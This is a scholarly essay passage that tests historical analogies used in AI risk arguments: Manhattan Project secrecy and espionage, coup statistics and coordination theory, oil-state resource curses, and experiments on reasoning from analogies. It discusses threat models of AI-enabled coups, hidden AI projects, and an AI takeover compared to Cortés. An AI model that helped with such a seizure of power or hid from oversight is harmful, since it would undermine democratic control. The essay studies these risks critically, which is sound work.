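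Part of the result depends on the unit of time. Because φ is the chance of at least one leak in a year, it cannot exceed 1, however many people know. The model therefore gives even a secret shared by everyone on Earth a 5% chance of lasting three years. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same model with weeks instead of years. This raises the chance that a secret known to 130,000 people is exposed within three years from 71% to about 79%. For 1,000 people the change makes almost no difference.

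The assumption that people leak independently is doubtful as well. A scandal or an unpopular order can turn many insiders against a project at once, and strong loyalty can keep them all quiet. According to the official history of the Manhattan Project, people protected its secrets mainly out of patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. A company hiding a dangerous AI system from its own country might not be able to count on either motive.

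The formula also assumes that one leak is enough to end a secret. The Manhattan Project had more than 1,500 known leaks in about 220,000 person-years of work, or roughly one a year for every 150 people. That rate is well over a thousand times Grimes's p, yet none of the leaks reached a reader who both understood it and was free to publish it. Censorship, loyal editors and the strangeness of the idea were much of the reason the secret held, and a count of insiders leaves them out.

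Finally, Grimes's cases cover public exposure and leave out espionage. At least five of the people on Ord's list of key Soviet spies worked on the bomb project or its Canadian branch. Five in 220,000 person-years is about 23 per million person-years, between five and six times Grimes's p for public exposure, and other spies may never have been identified. The spies also did not act independently, since several came through the same communist networks. Cairncross, who also worked at Bletchley Park, passed decoded German messages from there to Moscow about thirty years before the British public knew that Bletchley Park had broken the codes.

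Cutting staff may protect a secret project better from public exposure than from espionage. A foreign agency that wants an AI developer's secrets can try to recruit one of the few people who still know them, or break into the computers instead. An automated project could therefore lead to the outcome Kokotajlo fears, in which a rival government knows about the system but the developer's own legislature doesn't.

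## Counting coups and oil states

A project that needs fewer people is easier to hide, and it may also be easier to turn against a government. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They have in mind AI systems far more capable than any that existed when they wrote, so much of their case is a forecast. But it begins with the history of coups, which, unlike conquests of empires by a few hundred adventurers, have happened often enough for researchers to count them.

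### The argument from history

Hadshar points out that leaders of large projects need other people's cooperation, and Davidson and colleagues apply this point to coups. Anyone staging a coup has to win over human soldiers. In mature democracies soldiers hardly ever join, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. In other countries, coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces did not intervene. Davidson and colleagues argue that if AI systems replaced the soldiers, a plotter might no longer need anyone's cooperation, and democracies would lose the protection that has kept coups rare.

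The small coups are slightly at odds with the claim that coups need cooperation. If sixty soldiers can remove a president, a plotter needs only a few participants, provided that thousands of others do nothing. Davidson and colleagues recognise this and list reasons why troops have stayed out, such as fear of bloodshed, sympathy with the coup, confusion and inertia. On this reading, a democracy's main protection is everyone else's willingness to resist.

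Those people can be unarmed civilians. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as chancellor. Most army commanders refused to fight the rebels, but civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, workers held a general strike, and he gave up within five days. This case supports the argument about AI better than the small coups do, because Davidson and colleagues also fear that strikes would lose their force if AI could do the strikers' work.

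### Gabon, Dahomey and Ghana

Davidson and colleagues give their examples of small coups in a footnote. They write that 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'Ba of Gabon in 1963, that 60 troops deposed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and that only ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Their source for all three is page 16 of *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), by the political scientist Erica De Bruin.

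The Gabon example has the wrong year and the wrong result. According to *Gabon Coup Reversed* (1964), from the news digest Facts on File, the uprising took place on 17 February 1964. French troops flew in the next day and captured the rebels' camp on 19 February after a five-hour fight, and M'Ba was president again on 20 February. In *The Barrel of a Gun*, a study of African coups, First (1970) covers Gabon in a chapter on failed coups and says the rebels held power for just under two days. The footnote's figure of 150 soldiers matches the one that SenePlus' *Leon Mba, premier president de la Republique gabonaise* gives for the February 1964 uprising, so the footnote is not referring to an earlier coup.

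The mistake could have started in De Bruin's book or in the copying from it. The year is easy to get wrong, since soldiers did overthrow the presidents of Togo and Dahomey in 1963. The word "successfully" is harder to explain, because the Gabon coup doesn't meet the definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), which Davidson and colleagues rely on for their total of past coups. That paper counts a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

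It is still a useful case because it shows what happens when an outside power intervenes. France's information minister said after the coup that his government could not let a few men with machine guns take a presidential palace whenever they liked, and disclosed that France had intervened ten times since 1960 under its agreements with new African states. Davidson and colleagues worry most about a coup in the country that leads in AI, currently the United States, where no stronger power could intervene to reverse it.

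The Dahomey example is sound. Baynham, in *Armed Forces and Intervention in Tropical Africa*, and First both report that 60 paratroopers removed Soglo in December 1967. Time magazine put the whole army at 1,500 men two years later, so the paratroopers were about 4% of it. But they had a lot of help. Trade unions were striking against pay cuts, and Soglo had tried to use army units to break the strikes. Major Maurice Kouandété disliked using soldiers against workers and turned his units on Soglo instead. The unions then asked the new rulers for their lost wages back.

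The number of soldiers visible during a coup can be a poor guide to how many support it. Plotters who have coordinated extensively beforehand may not need to move troops visibly at all, according to a passage from De Bruin's book quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*.

In Kouandété's case, soldiers' freedom to disobey protected the strikers in Dahomey but also brought down the government. Soldiers who always obeyed the lawful head of state could not stage a military coup, but they could help that leader become a dictator. An army of obedient AI systems might similarly make military coups rarer and takeovers by heads of state more likely.

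Ghana's coup of 31 December 1981 succeeded too. Jerry Rawlings, a former air force officer who had ruled briefly in 1979, overthrew an elected president and was still in power when Baynham was writing in early 1985. He was already a hero to many ordinary soldiers, so the few men who began the coup had good reason to expect others to join them or keep out of the way.

The error about Gabon barely weakens the claim that small forces can succeed, because Dahomey and Ghana are enough to show that it is possible. Davidson and colleagues could replace the Gabon example with Ghana's earlier coup of 1966, in which, according to First, 500 troops from an army of 10,000 overthrew Kwame Nkrumah. However, none of these countries was a mature democracy. Soglo had himself taken power in a coup, Nkrumah had made Ghana a one-party state, and the government that Rawlings removed in 1981 was little more than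 two years old. The cases prove that a few soldiers can bring down a weak government, but applying them to the United States or Britain requires a further argument.

### How many coups fail

Davidson and colleagues also write that there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. That is correct, but it leaves out the number of attempts. Powell and Thyne count 457 attempts in those years, of which 227 succeeded.

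| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Successful | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 87 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 70 | 48.3% |
| Middle East | 72 | 33 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 33 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 4 | 33.3% |
| World | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |

Outside Europe, the number of coup attempts varies a great deal, but their success rate hardly does. Europe has been safe from coups mostly because few people attempted them. Potential plotters usually don't act when they expect to fail, so if a new technology such as AI improved their odds, the first result might be more attempts.

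The success rate of about one half is also subject to selection bias. People tend to launch a coup when they think it will work, so a randomly chosen group of angry officers would do much worse. Powell and Thyne also leave out plots that never became an open attempt, partly because governments invent plots to justify repression. The *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois's Cline Center includes such plots. It lists 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% among the open attempts and 41% if the conspiracies count as failures. Even the lower figure overestimates a plot's chances, since nobody can list the conspiracies that their members quietly abandoned.

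Any such count depends on many small decisions. Powell and Thyne started from 14 earlier datasets and rejected about 800 of the events in them. They could find no evidence for 171, another 153 turned out to be fighting by rebels, and 139 were too vague to match to a particular coup. The Cline Center withdrew one version of its data because it had wrongly labeled a single event a "conspiracy".

The definition is a bigger problem for anyone who wants a base rate for AI-enabled coups. Powell and Thyne count only illegal, open attempts by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting leader. They exclude 52 cases in which leaders seized extra power for themselves. Davidson and colleagues think military officials, heads of state and the leaders of AI projects are most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Of these groups, Powell and Thyne's data give a base rate only for military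 officials, because they would omit a head of state who dissolved the legislature and a coup by the chief executive of a private company, who is outside the state.

Whether the United States has had a coup attempt also depends on the definition. The Cline Center classified the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 as an attempted coup. Powell and Thyne's definition excludes it because the sitting president was not the target. De Bruin said in a Hamilton College interview, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, that she had never expected anyone to think her book relevant to the United States.

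### Why soldiers join or stay out

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh offers an explanation of how sixty soldiers can defeat an army. He draws on interviews with participants in Ghana's coups and on a list of coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000. Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do, as when drivers choose which side of the road to use. He rejects the idea that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger side wins, or like an election, which the more popular side wins.

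Most soldiers dread a civil war inside their own army and don't want to end up on the losing side. In a coup, they therefore try to work out who will win, which depends on who other soldiers think will win, so a small group can win if everyone comes to believe that it already has.

Some invented numbers show how this can override what soldiers want. Suppose a soldier prefers the government and values siding with it at L points, but would lose 10 points by ending up on the losing side. Let q be the soldier's estimate of the chance that the coup will succeed. Staying loyal is then worth L − 10q, and joining the coup is worth −10(1 − q). Joining is the better choice when

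q > (10 + L) ÷ 20

If L is 1, the soldier joins once the coup seems more than 55% likely to succeed, despite preferring the government. If L is 6, the coup must seem more than 80% likely to succeed. If L is above 10, the soldier stays loyal however likely the coup is to succeed. So once a coup seems likely to succeed, a soldier's preference for democracy makes much difference only if it is strong.

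This account also fits failed coups. In April 1961 four retired French generals seized Algiers to stop President de Gaulle from giving up Algeria. De Gaulle spoke to the nation on radio and television. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios, many refused to follow the generals, and the revolt collapsed within days. Singh also finds that senior officers, who can coordinate through the normal chain of command, succeed in about two-thirds of their attempts, while soldiers from the lower ranks succeed in fewer than a third.

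*Preventing Coups d'état* (De Bruin, 2018) suggests that coordination is only part of the explanation. Many rulers keep a second armed force, such as a presidential guard, to balance the regular army. De Bruin found that this makes coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gives some soldiers a reason to resist, and less because it makes coordination between forces harder. A guard may fight because its members expect to lose their jobs under the new rulers.

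Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that armed forces buy AI systems from several independent developers. The precedent is encouraging, but the mechanism might not work with AI. An AI system has no salary or rank to defend, so a second supplier would help only if its systems reliably refused to take part in a coup.

In Singh's theory, soldiers hesitate during a coup because they don't know what the others will do. If most soldiers were replaced by AI systems that always obeyed one commander, that hesitation would largely disappear, and a coup would become more like a battle, which Singh says it is not. An army that was only partly automated would still contain people who could decide to resist, and their numbers and weapons would matter more than they did in Dahomey.

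### What a clean record can show

Powell and Thyne sort coups by region rather than by type of government, but Davidson and colleagues cite studies that found coups are rare in mature democracies and more common in countries that mix democratic and autocratic features. "Rare" can mean a chance of one in a hundred a year or one in ten thousand, and a record with no coups can help distinguish between the two.

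Suppose that an event has the same chance p of happening in any country in any year, and that the years are independent. The chance of seeing no cases in n country-years is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A very high p would make a clean record almost impossible, so the record rules it out. By convention, the upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

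Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, which uses an updated version of Powell and Thyne's data, records no coup attempt in South Africa since 1950. If the record runs to the end of 2024, n is 75 and the upper limit is 3 ÷ 75, or 4% a year. The world had an average of about 140 independent countries between 1950 and 2010, so the 457 attempts in that period amount to roughly 5% per country per year. Seventy-five years without an attempt therefore barely show that South Africa is safer than average.

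Pooling many countries gives a much tighter limit. In *Modernization* (1997), Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi studied how long democracies lasted between 1950 and 1990. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years with an average income above that of Argentina in 1975, and none of them collapsed. Of the 69 poorer democracies, 39 collapsed. A successful coup would normally end a democracy, so the rich countries' record also covers coups. The upper limit is 3 ÷ 736, or about 0.41% a year.

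An annual risk at that upper limit would give any one country an 18% chance of collapse over fifty years, and thirty rich democracies would see a collapse about every eight years. The true risk may be far lower, but 736 years without a collapse are too few to rule this rate out. In 2006 soldiers overthrew the elected government of Thailand, which by standard estimates was then slightly richer than Argentina had been. A reader who had taken "none so far" to mean "never" would have been wrong, whereas the upper limit was consistent with such a coup.

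The result depends heavily on the reference class. Przeworski and Limongi sorted democracies by income. If they are sorted by age instead, the count is no longer zero, because Chile had held regular elections for about forty years when its armed forces seized power in 1973. Excluding Chile as not really a mature democracy would keep the count at zero, but only by choosing the class to fit the result. The calculation also treats every year as an independent trial. Many of the rich democracies were allies during the same Cold War, so their 736 years provide less evidence than 736 independent trials would.

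For AI, the most important assumption is that p stays the same. All 736 years come from countries where a plotter had to win over human soldiers, or at least count on them to stand aside. If that requirement disappeared, those years would no longer be evidence about the risk. No country has yet had a fully automated army for even a year, so for such countries n is zero and the rule gives no limit. The risk would not necessarily be high, but people would have to judge it on other grounds.

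Something similar happened in Africa, where Baynham reports that many scholars in the early 1960s expected the armies of the newly independent states to play little part in politics. The armies were small and had inherited a tradition of staying out of politics from their European officers. But by mid-1970, Baynham's count of coups and other sudden changes of power with heavy army involvement had passed 30. The armies had stayed out of politics under European command, and that command had ended. Ghana replaced its last British officers in 1961 and had its first coup in 1966. Nigeria's army was fully African by 1965, and the country had its first coup in January 1966.

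Besides the change of officers, Baynham blames factors such as hurried promotions, regional rivalries and weak civilian institutions. He also doubts the theory, associated with the political scientist Samuel Huntington, that professional training keeps soldiers out of politics. A professional officer may feel loyal to the state rather than to the government of the day, and may overthrow the government to save the state. Davidson and colleagues cite Huntington among their sources for the claim that soldiers in mature democracies are loyal. If Huntington's theory is wrong, they need another explanation of why those democracies have been safe.

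Przeworski's explanation is that in a rich country, people who lose an election have too much to lose by fighting over the result. If so, replacing soldiers with machines might do less harm than Davidson and colleagues fear, because the rich and powerful would still have good reasons not to risk what they have. But AI might also make power much more valuable, in which case the same explanation would predict more danger. The 736 years fit both explanations, so they cannot show which is right.

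### Oil money and AI money

Davidson and colleagues also use the history of oil states to explain how AI could weaken a democracy well before anyone attempted a coup. Governments that live on oil money often answer less to their citizens, which political scientists consider part of the "resource curse". If a government could live on taxes from AI companies instead, its leaders might lose their economic reason to keep citizens prosperous.

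They take this idea from Luke Drago's essay *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), which he and Rudolf Laine later expanded into a series. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies now pay for schools, roads and hospitals partly because they need productive workers. Once AI does the work, that reason disappears, and the powerful can earn more by investing in machines than in people. Hadshar makes a broader version of the argument about labour, but the intelligence curse has the advantage of a source case that researchers have studied statistically for decades.

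The political scientist Michael Ross published the best-known early test, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Using data on 113 states between 1971 and 1997, he found that countries which depended more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income, religion and region. Ross proposed that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support, and pay for police and soldiers. In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), Kevin Tsui tried to isolate oil's causal effect using the size of oil discoveries, which depends largely on geology. He estimated that finding 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq originally had, leaves a country almost 20 percentage points less democratic after thirty years than it would otherwise have been.

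Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They pointed out that many oil states might have been dictatorships anyway, for reasons older than their oil. They followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800, and found no sign that countries became less democratic as they came to rely on oil or minerals. In some of their tests, countries became more democratic.

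Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014), using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They found that oil did hold back democracy, but only from around 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then many governments nationalised their oil industries and collected the money themselves. This fits the proposed mechanism well, since oil should free a ruler from relying on taxpayers only if the ruler gets the revenue. But Andersen and Ross arrived at this finding after seeing a result they disputed, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than a prediction made in advance.

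If they are right, the AI version of the resource curse depends on who ends up with the profits. A government that lets AI companies keep most of the money would still need to tax its citizens. Those citizens might then face powerful companies rather than a self-sufficient state, and oil states are a poor guide to that problem.

Experiments in Ghana and Uganda also count against the idea that people watch a government more closely when it spends their own taxes. Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues (2019) varied whether public money appeared to come from taxes, oil or foreign aid, and found that people were about equally willing to hold the government to account in each case. But the experiments tested only the citizens' side of the resource curse. A ruler with oil money may face as many complaints as any other ruler and have less reason to act on them.

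Norway is the standard counterexample. It had parliamentary government from 1884, long before oil companies made their first big discovery there in 1969. The state taxes oil profits at 78%, saves the revenue in a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund each year. Norway has remained one of the most democratic countries in the world.

Norway shows that a government can collect enormous resource revenue without neglecting its citizens, but one country is little evidence of how likely that is. Production began in 1971, so by the end of 2025 Norway had been an oil-producing democracy for 55 years, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on the annual chance of democratic collapse at about 5%. Britain, Canada and the Netherlands also stayed democratic after finding oil or gas, which improves the odds somewhat. Most of the statistical evidence concerns dictatorships that oil helped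 to survive, while established democracies that strike oil are a different reference class with better prospects.

Norway also differs from the world that Drago and Laine describe. Withdrawals from the oil fund pay for only about a fifth to a quarter of the government's budget, and most of the rest comes from taxing people and businesses outside the oil industry. Norway's leaders still need Norwegians to work, which gives citizens bargaining power. The country's institutions have held up despite the temptation of easy money, but they have never had to survive without that bargaining power.

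The small Gulf monarchies may be closer to that world. In Qatar, foreigners do most of the work and citizens pay no income tax, so the state depends on its citizens for neither labour nor revenue. It still gives them free health care and well-paid public jobs. The migrant workers have far fewer rights, because employers can easily replace them. Qatar counts against a simple version of the argument, in which people lose their share of the wealth as soon as nobody needs their labour. Its citizens keep their share partly because the ruling family wants their loyalty. But they have less security than Norwegians, since they could not vote out a ruler who changed his mind.

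One way to tell whether a country is starting to resemble an oil state is to look at where its government gets its revenue. In fiscal year 2024, the US federal government got about 84% of its revenue from individual income and payroll taxes and about 11% from corporate income tax. If taxes on AI companies replaced most of that 84%, the comparison with oil states would be much stronger.

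## Experiments and field studies of people reasoning from history

Someone who compares AI revenue to Norway's oil revenue will be more optimistic about its effect on governments than someone who compares it to Iraq's. Both countries are real precedents, so it matters why a person thinks of one rather than the other. Psychologists have studied this question in experiments, and historians have studied it in government records.

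### Reminders of Munich and Vietnam

*Seeing the past in the present* (Gilovich, 1981) reports the best-known experiment. Gilovich asked Stanford students taking a course on international conflict to advise the United States on an invented crisis in which a totalitarian country was threatening a small democratic neighbour. The relevant facts were the same for everyone, but the incidental details differed. In one version, refugees were fleeing in boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall, which might remind a reader of the Second World War. In another, the refugees were in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the Secretary of State during the Vietnam War.

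Students who read the Second World War version recommended a more forceful response, even though the name of a building is no reason to send troops. They didn't rate the crisis as any more similar to the Second World War than the other students did, so they were probably unaware of what had influenced them. If so, asking people whether an analogy has swayed them is a poor way to find out.

The experiment doesn't show which recommendation was right. If the invented crisis was like 1938, when Britain and France agreed at Munich to let Hitler annex part of Czechoslovakia, the mention of boxcars pushed students towards a good answer for a bad reason. Likewise, a writer on AI may have thought of the atomic bomb only because a film about it had just come out, and the comparison could still be sound.

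Gentner reports a similar pattern from laboratory studies of problem-solving. People often fail to recall a useful past case that they know well, and the cases they do recall tend to resemble the new one in surface features rather than underlying structure. Other researchers later disputed these findings. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, add that surface features matter most when people search their memories, but that people are fairly good at comparing how two cases work once somebody has put them side by side.

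Spellman and Holyoak studied how people reasoned from the comparison between Saddam Hussein and Hitler while Americans were debating it. On 17 and 18 January 1991, just after the Gulf War began, they asked 122 psychology students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to suppose that Saddam was Hitler and then name the Second World War counterparts of President George H. W. Bush, the United States, Iraq, Kuwait and Saudi Arabia.

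Forty-one students gave no counterpart for Bush, the United States or both, and other exclusions left only 42 in the main analysis. Of those, 34 (81%) matched Bush and the United States with a leader and his own country, either Franklin Roosevelt and the United States or Churchill and Britain. The choice also affected how students matched other countries. Among those who matched the United States with itself and gave a counterpart for Saudi Arabia, 8 of 16 chose Britain, compared with none of the seven who had matched the United States with Britain.

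In a second experiment, 76 other students first read one of four short histories of the Second World War, all accurate but emphasising different people and countries. Fifty students gave clear answers, and 44 of them (88%) again matched Bush and the United States to a leader and that leader's own country, even though two of the histories were written to encourage mismatched pairs. The histories did change which pair the students chose. Most of those who read about Churchill's leadership matched Bush to Churchill, and most of those who read about Roosevelt's matched him to Roosevelt.

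So a speaker can influence how people draw an analogy without saying anything false. The choice of roles might also change the advice, since Britain went to war in 1939 over an attack on Poland, while the United States waited until it was attacked itself. This is an inference, because Spellman and Holyoak didn't ask the students what Bush should do.

Analogies about AI can also be read in more than one way. In Kokotajlo's comparison with the conquistadors, the AI is Cortés, but an AI company could be the Spanish crown that profited from him or the local allies who helped him win. A takeover looks like a good investment for the company if it is the crown, but a mistake if it is one of the allies.

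### What officials said in private

Unlike students advising on an imaginary crisis, officials have experience and something at stake. Sceptics suspect that officials decide first and then pick a historical analogy to persuade others. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong tested this suspicion in *Analogies at War* (1992), using interviews with senior officials and declassified documents about President Lyndon Johnson's decisions in 1965 to fight a ground war in Vietnam. The documents are useful for this test because an official who uses an analogy only as propaganda has little reason to rely on it in a secret memo.

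Khong lists six tasks that an analogy can perform for a decision-maker:

- defining what kind of situation this is
- assessing what is at stake
- suggesting what to do
- predicting how likely each option is to succeed
- judging whether an option is morally right
- warning of an option's dangers

Johnson's advisers used the Korean War analogy for all six tasks. It made Vietnam look like an invasion of one state by another rather than a civil war. It suggested that American troops could save the South, as they had in Korea, and that doing so was right. It also suggested a danger, because China had entered the Korean War in 1950 as American forces approached its border. According to Khong, this is why Johnson intervened but escalated gradually. The Munich analogy made the stakes seem higher, but it couldn't help anyone choose between limited and all-out war.

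A third analogy pointed the other way. In 1954 Vietnamese forces had captured the French base at Dien Bien Phu and ended French rule. George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned that the United States could lose as France had. Other officials replied that the American position was quite different because France had been a colonial power fighting an unpopular war with a divided public.

Khong's argument is stronger than a count of how often officials mentioned Korea, because he uses the analogy to explain which of several options they chose. But a rival explanation also predicts gradual escalation. Johnson was trying to get a large programme of domestic reforms through Congress, which full mobilisation for war would have put at risk, and he could have feared China without thinking about Korea. The private documents make it hard to believe that the analogies were only for show, but they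 can't establish what Johnson would have done without them.

Ball had also criticised the Korean analogy in a memo of October 1964. He pointed out that the United States had a United Nations mandate, a stable local government to defend and an open invasion to repel in Korea, but none of these in Vietnam. He had therefore set out the most important differences between the two cases months before the ground war began, but the United States still went ahead with it.

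### Listing likenesses and differences

The Harvard historian Ernest May argued in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) that policymakers tend to seize on the first comparison that comes to mind without checking whether it fits. In 1986 he and the political scientist Richard Neustadt published *Thinking in Time*, which offers officials simple exercises for slowing themselves down. *A Framework for Foresight* (Donato, 2024) recommends that the American military and government build these exercises into their normal planning.

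The group writes down what is known, unclear and presumed before discussing what to do. When somebody brings up a past case, the group lists its similarities to the present one and its differences from it. May advised further discussion if the group can't find at least three of each. Other exercises include drawing a timeline of the issue as far back as it goes and asking people to estimate the odds of the outcome they expect.

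The group should also ask what new evidence would change a presumption, which Neustadt and May call Alexander's question. It is named after Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the government's advisory committee during the swine flu scare of 1976. A soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey had died of a flu virus that reminded health officials of the 1918 pandemic, and they wanted to vaccinate the whole country. Alexander asked what evidence would make his colleagues reconsider, but they never settled on an answer. More than 40 million Americans got the vaccine, and the epidemic didn't come.

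The exercise might be applied to Hadshar's argument about labour and AI. We know that large projects have needed many willing people, but it is unclear how soon AI systems could replace them. The argument also rests on the presumption that these systems will eventually do nearly all valuable work. Alexander's question would then be how many essential jobs would have to stay human, and for how long, before Hadshar changed the forecast.

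Neustadt and May's main success story is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President John F. Kennedy's advisers used few analogies and examined the ones they used. They dropped comparisons with the Suez Crisis and the Berlin blockade, but took seriously the objection that a surprise air strike on Cuba would resemble Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. Donato thinks this careful use of history helped defuse the crisis, but warns that it would be simplistic to give it all the credit.

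This is fairly weak evidence that the exercises improve decisions. Neustadt and May knew how each case had turned out when they sorted their examples into successes and "horror stories", so they could easily have mistaken a reckless group that got lucky for a wise one. Kennedy's team hadn't followed the procedure, which didn't exist yet. A group can also satisfy May's rule of three with similarities that are irrelevant to the outcome. As Ball's memo shows, a good list of differences is of little use if the people in charge have other reasons to go ahead.

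### Scoring analogies as forecasts

Forecasts are easier to assess than the wisdom of past decisions because they can eventually be checked against what happened. In *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green compared 106 forecasts by experts with 169 by novices about eight real conflicts, including a pay dispute between nurses and their employers and a quarrel between countries over river water. The forecasters read a description of each conflict and predicted what the parties would decide. Experts who relied on their own judgement did little better than novices, and neither group did much better than guessing. Experts with more experience were no more accurate than those with less.

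Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, tried to make experts' use of analogies more methodical. Each expert lists past cases that resemble the target situation, rates how similar each one is, and matches each case's outcome to one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then turns these answers into a forecast. Because the experts don't produce the forecast themselves, it is harder for them to start from a conclusion and work backwards, although they still choose the cases.

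On the same kind of problem, with eight conflicts, unaided experts' forecasts were accurate 32% of the time, compared with 46% for forecasts made from structured analogies. The gain is useful, about one extra correct forecast in every seven, but the method was still wrong more often than right. Letting experts collaborate did not help.

Experts who could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one made accurate forecasts 60% of the time. Nobody assigned experts to that group at random, so their accuracy may not come from the analogies. People who know of several similar disputes, and took part in one, may simply understand such disputes better. Some officials have worked on nationalising a company, but it is hard to see who would qualify for the most extreme AI scenarios, such as an AI-enabled coup, which nobody has lived through.

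Schubert predicts that the US government would step in if it came to see AI as a security threat. To illustrate the procedure, suppose an expert is asked whether the government would then take over a frontier AI developer's management, direct the developer's work while leaving its managers in place, or support it and otherwise leave it alone. The expert thinks of five American industries. The history in the table is real, but the similarity ratings, out of 10, are invented.

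| Past case | What the government did | Similarity | Matching outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft makers, 1940–45 | Paid for most new factories and decided what they would build | 7 | Directs |
| Chipmakers, 1980s | Subsidised research and negotiated a trade deal with Japan | 6 | Supports |
| Telephone companies, 1918 | Took control for a year | 5 | Takes over |
| Railways, 1917 | Took control for just over two years | 4 | Takes over |
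| Steel mills, 1952 | Seized them, until the Supreme Court ruled against it two months later | 3 | Takes over |

The administrator needs a rule for combining these. One option is to follow the most similar case, aircraft, and forecast that the government will direct the developer's work. Another is to add up the ratings for each outcome. Takeover then gets 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 points out of 25, or 48%, direction gets 28% and support gets 24%, so the forecast is a takeover. These percentages are shares of a weighted vote, not probabilities, because outcomes with 48% of the points won't necessarily happen 48% of the time.

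The steel mills are also hard to classify. President Harry Truman seized them, but the owners soon got them back. If the administrator counts the case as one where managers stayed in charge without direction, takeover falls to 9 points and ties with support at 36% each. An administrator who saw the ratings before choosing a rule or deciding how to count steel could get almost any answer.

The table also makes the expert's assumptions easy to criticise. All three takeovers happened during wars, so anyone who expects the decisive moment for AI to come in peacetime should probably rate them lower. The list leaves out industries that officials considered seizing but didn't, since few people remember those. Other experts would start with different industries, and people disagree about which past cases suit AI at all. But a critic can point to the row they disagree with, which is harder when a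 writer only asserts that AI companies are like the railways.

### Analogies that persuade the public

Voters hear most historical analogies in speeches, where the speaker has chosen the case. Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024), in *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, tested how well such analogies persuade people in three experiments on 4,444 Americans. In one, participants read that China had invaded Taiwan in 2030 and that the president had decided on a strong military response. Some also read that the president had justified the response by comparing the situation to Munich. Other scenarios used the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Bosnian War, the Vietnam War and the Philippine–American War.

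On average, an analogy raised the share of people who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points. It raised favourable views of the president's traits, such as competence and knowledge of history, by 14.2 points. The effect held for both Democrats and Republicans. The Vietnam and Philippine analogies had no clear effect, perhaps because they were arguments against overthrowing Iran's government, whereas the president planned a limited strike.

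However, the 7.4-point difference comes from a comparison with participants who read no justification at all, so part of the effect may come from hearing any reason. In the third experiment, which tested this possibility, the Munich analogy did better than an appeal to the president's gut feeling but no better than the advice of government experts. The published version, *Historical Analogies and Public Support for Foreign Policy Action* (2026), therefore treats analogies as one effective device among many.

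Real speeches may have less effect than invented ones. *The Effect of Historical Analogies on Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025) used excerpts from Volodymyr Zelensky's wartime appeals to four countries. He reminded Americans of Pearl Harbor and 9/11, the British of the Second World War, and Germans and Israelis of the Holocaust. The excerpts stirred emotions in all four countries, but they increased support for aiding Ukraine only in Israel, where people thought their government was doing too little. In the other three, most people who could be persuaded may already have been.

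There is much less evidence about AI. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the policies supported by people told that AI is like nuclear weapons with those supported by people told that it is like electricity. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected the metaphors that Americans use for AI, which can reveal attitudes that people find hard to put into words. But it didn't assign the metaphors at random, so it can't show whether thinking of AI as a thief makes people distrust it or the other way round.

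The recent experiments closest to this topic test metaphors and messages that don't refer to history. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to say that AI "echoes" and "amplifies" society's biases. This advice draws on surveys of 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023, described in the institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). Before answering questions, participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or saw no message. The amplifier metaphor made them more likely to recognise that AI is not automatically objective. Its effect on whether they thought biased AI could harm people of colour was marginal, missing the usual standard for statistical significance.

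FrameWorks wanted people to worry less about AI taking over and more about biased data, and it counts that shift as a success. A group with the opposite priorities could use the same surveys to find the words that make a takeover sound likely. Such experiments measure whether a message changes people's views, which a misleading message can also do.

In an experiment on 2,142 Americans, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025, *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*) found that positive messages about AI's effect on the environment lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies to help people adopt AI-enabled technology. Because the messages contained claims about AI's effects, participants may have been responding to new information rather than to a new way of looking at AI.

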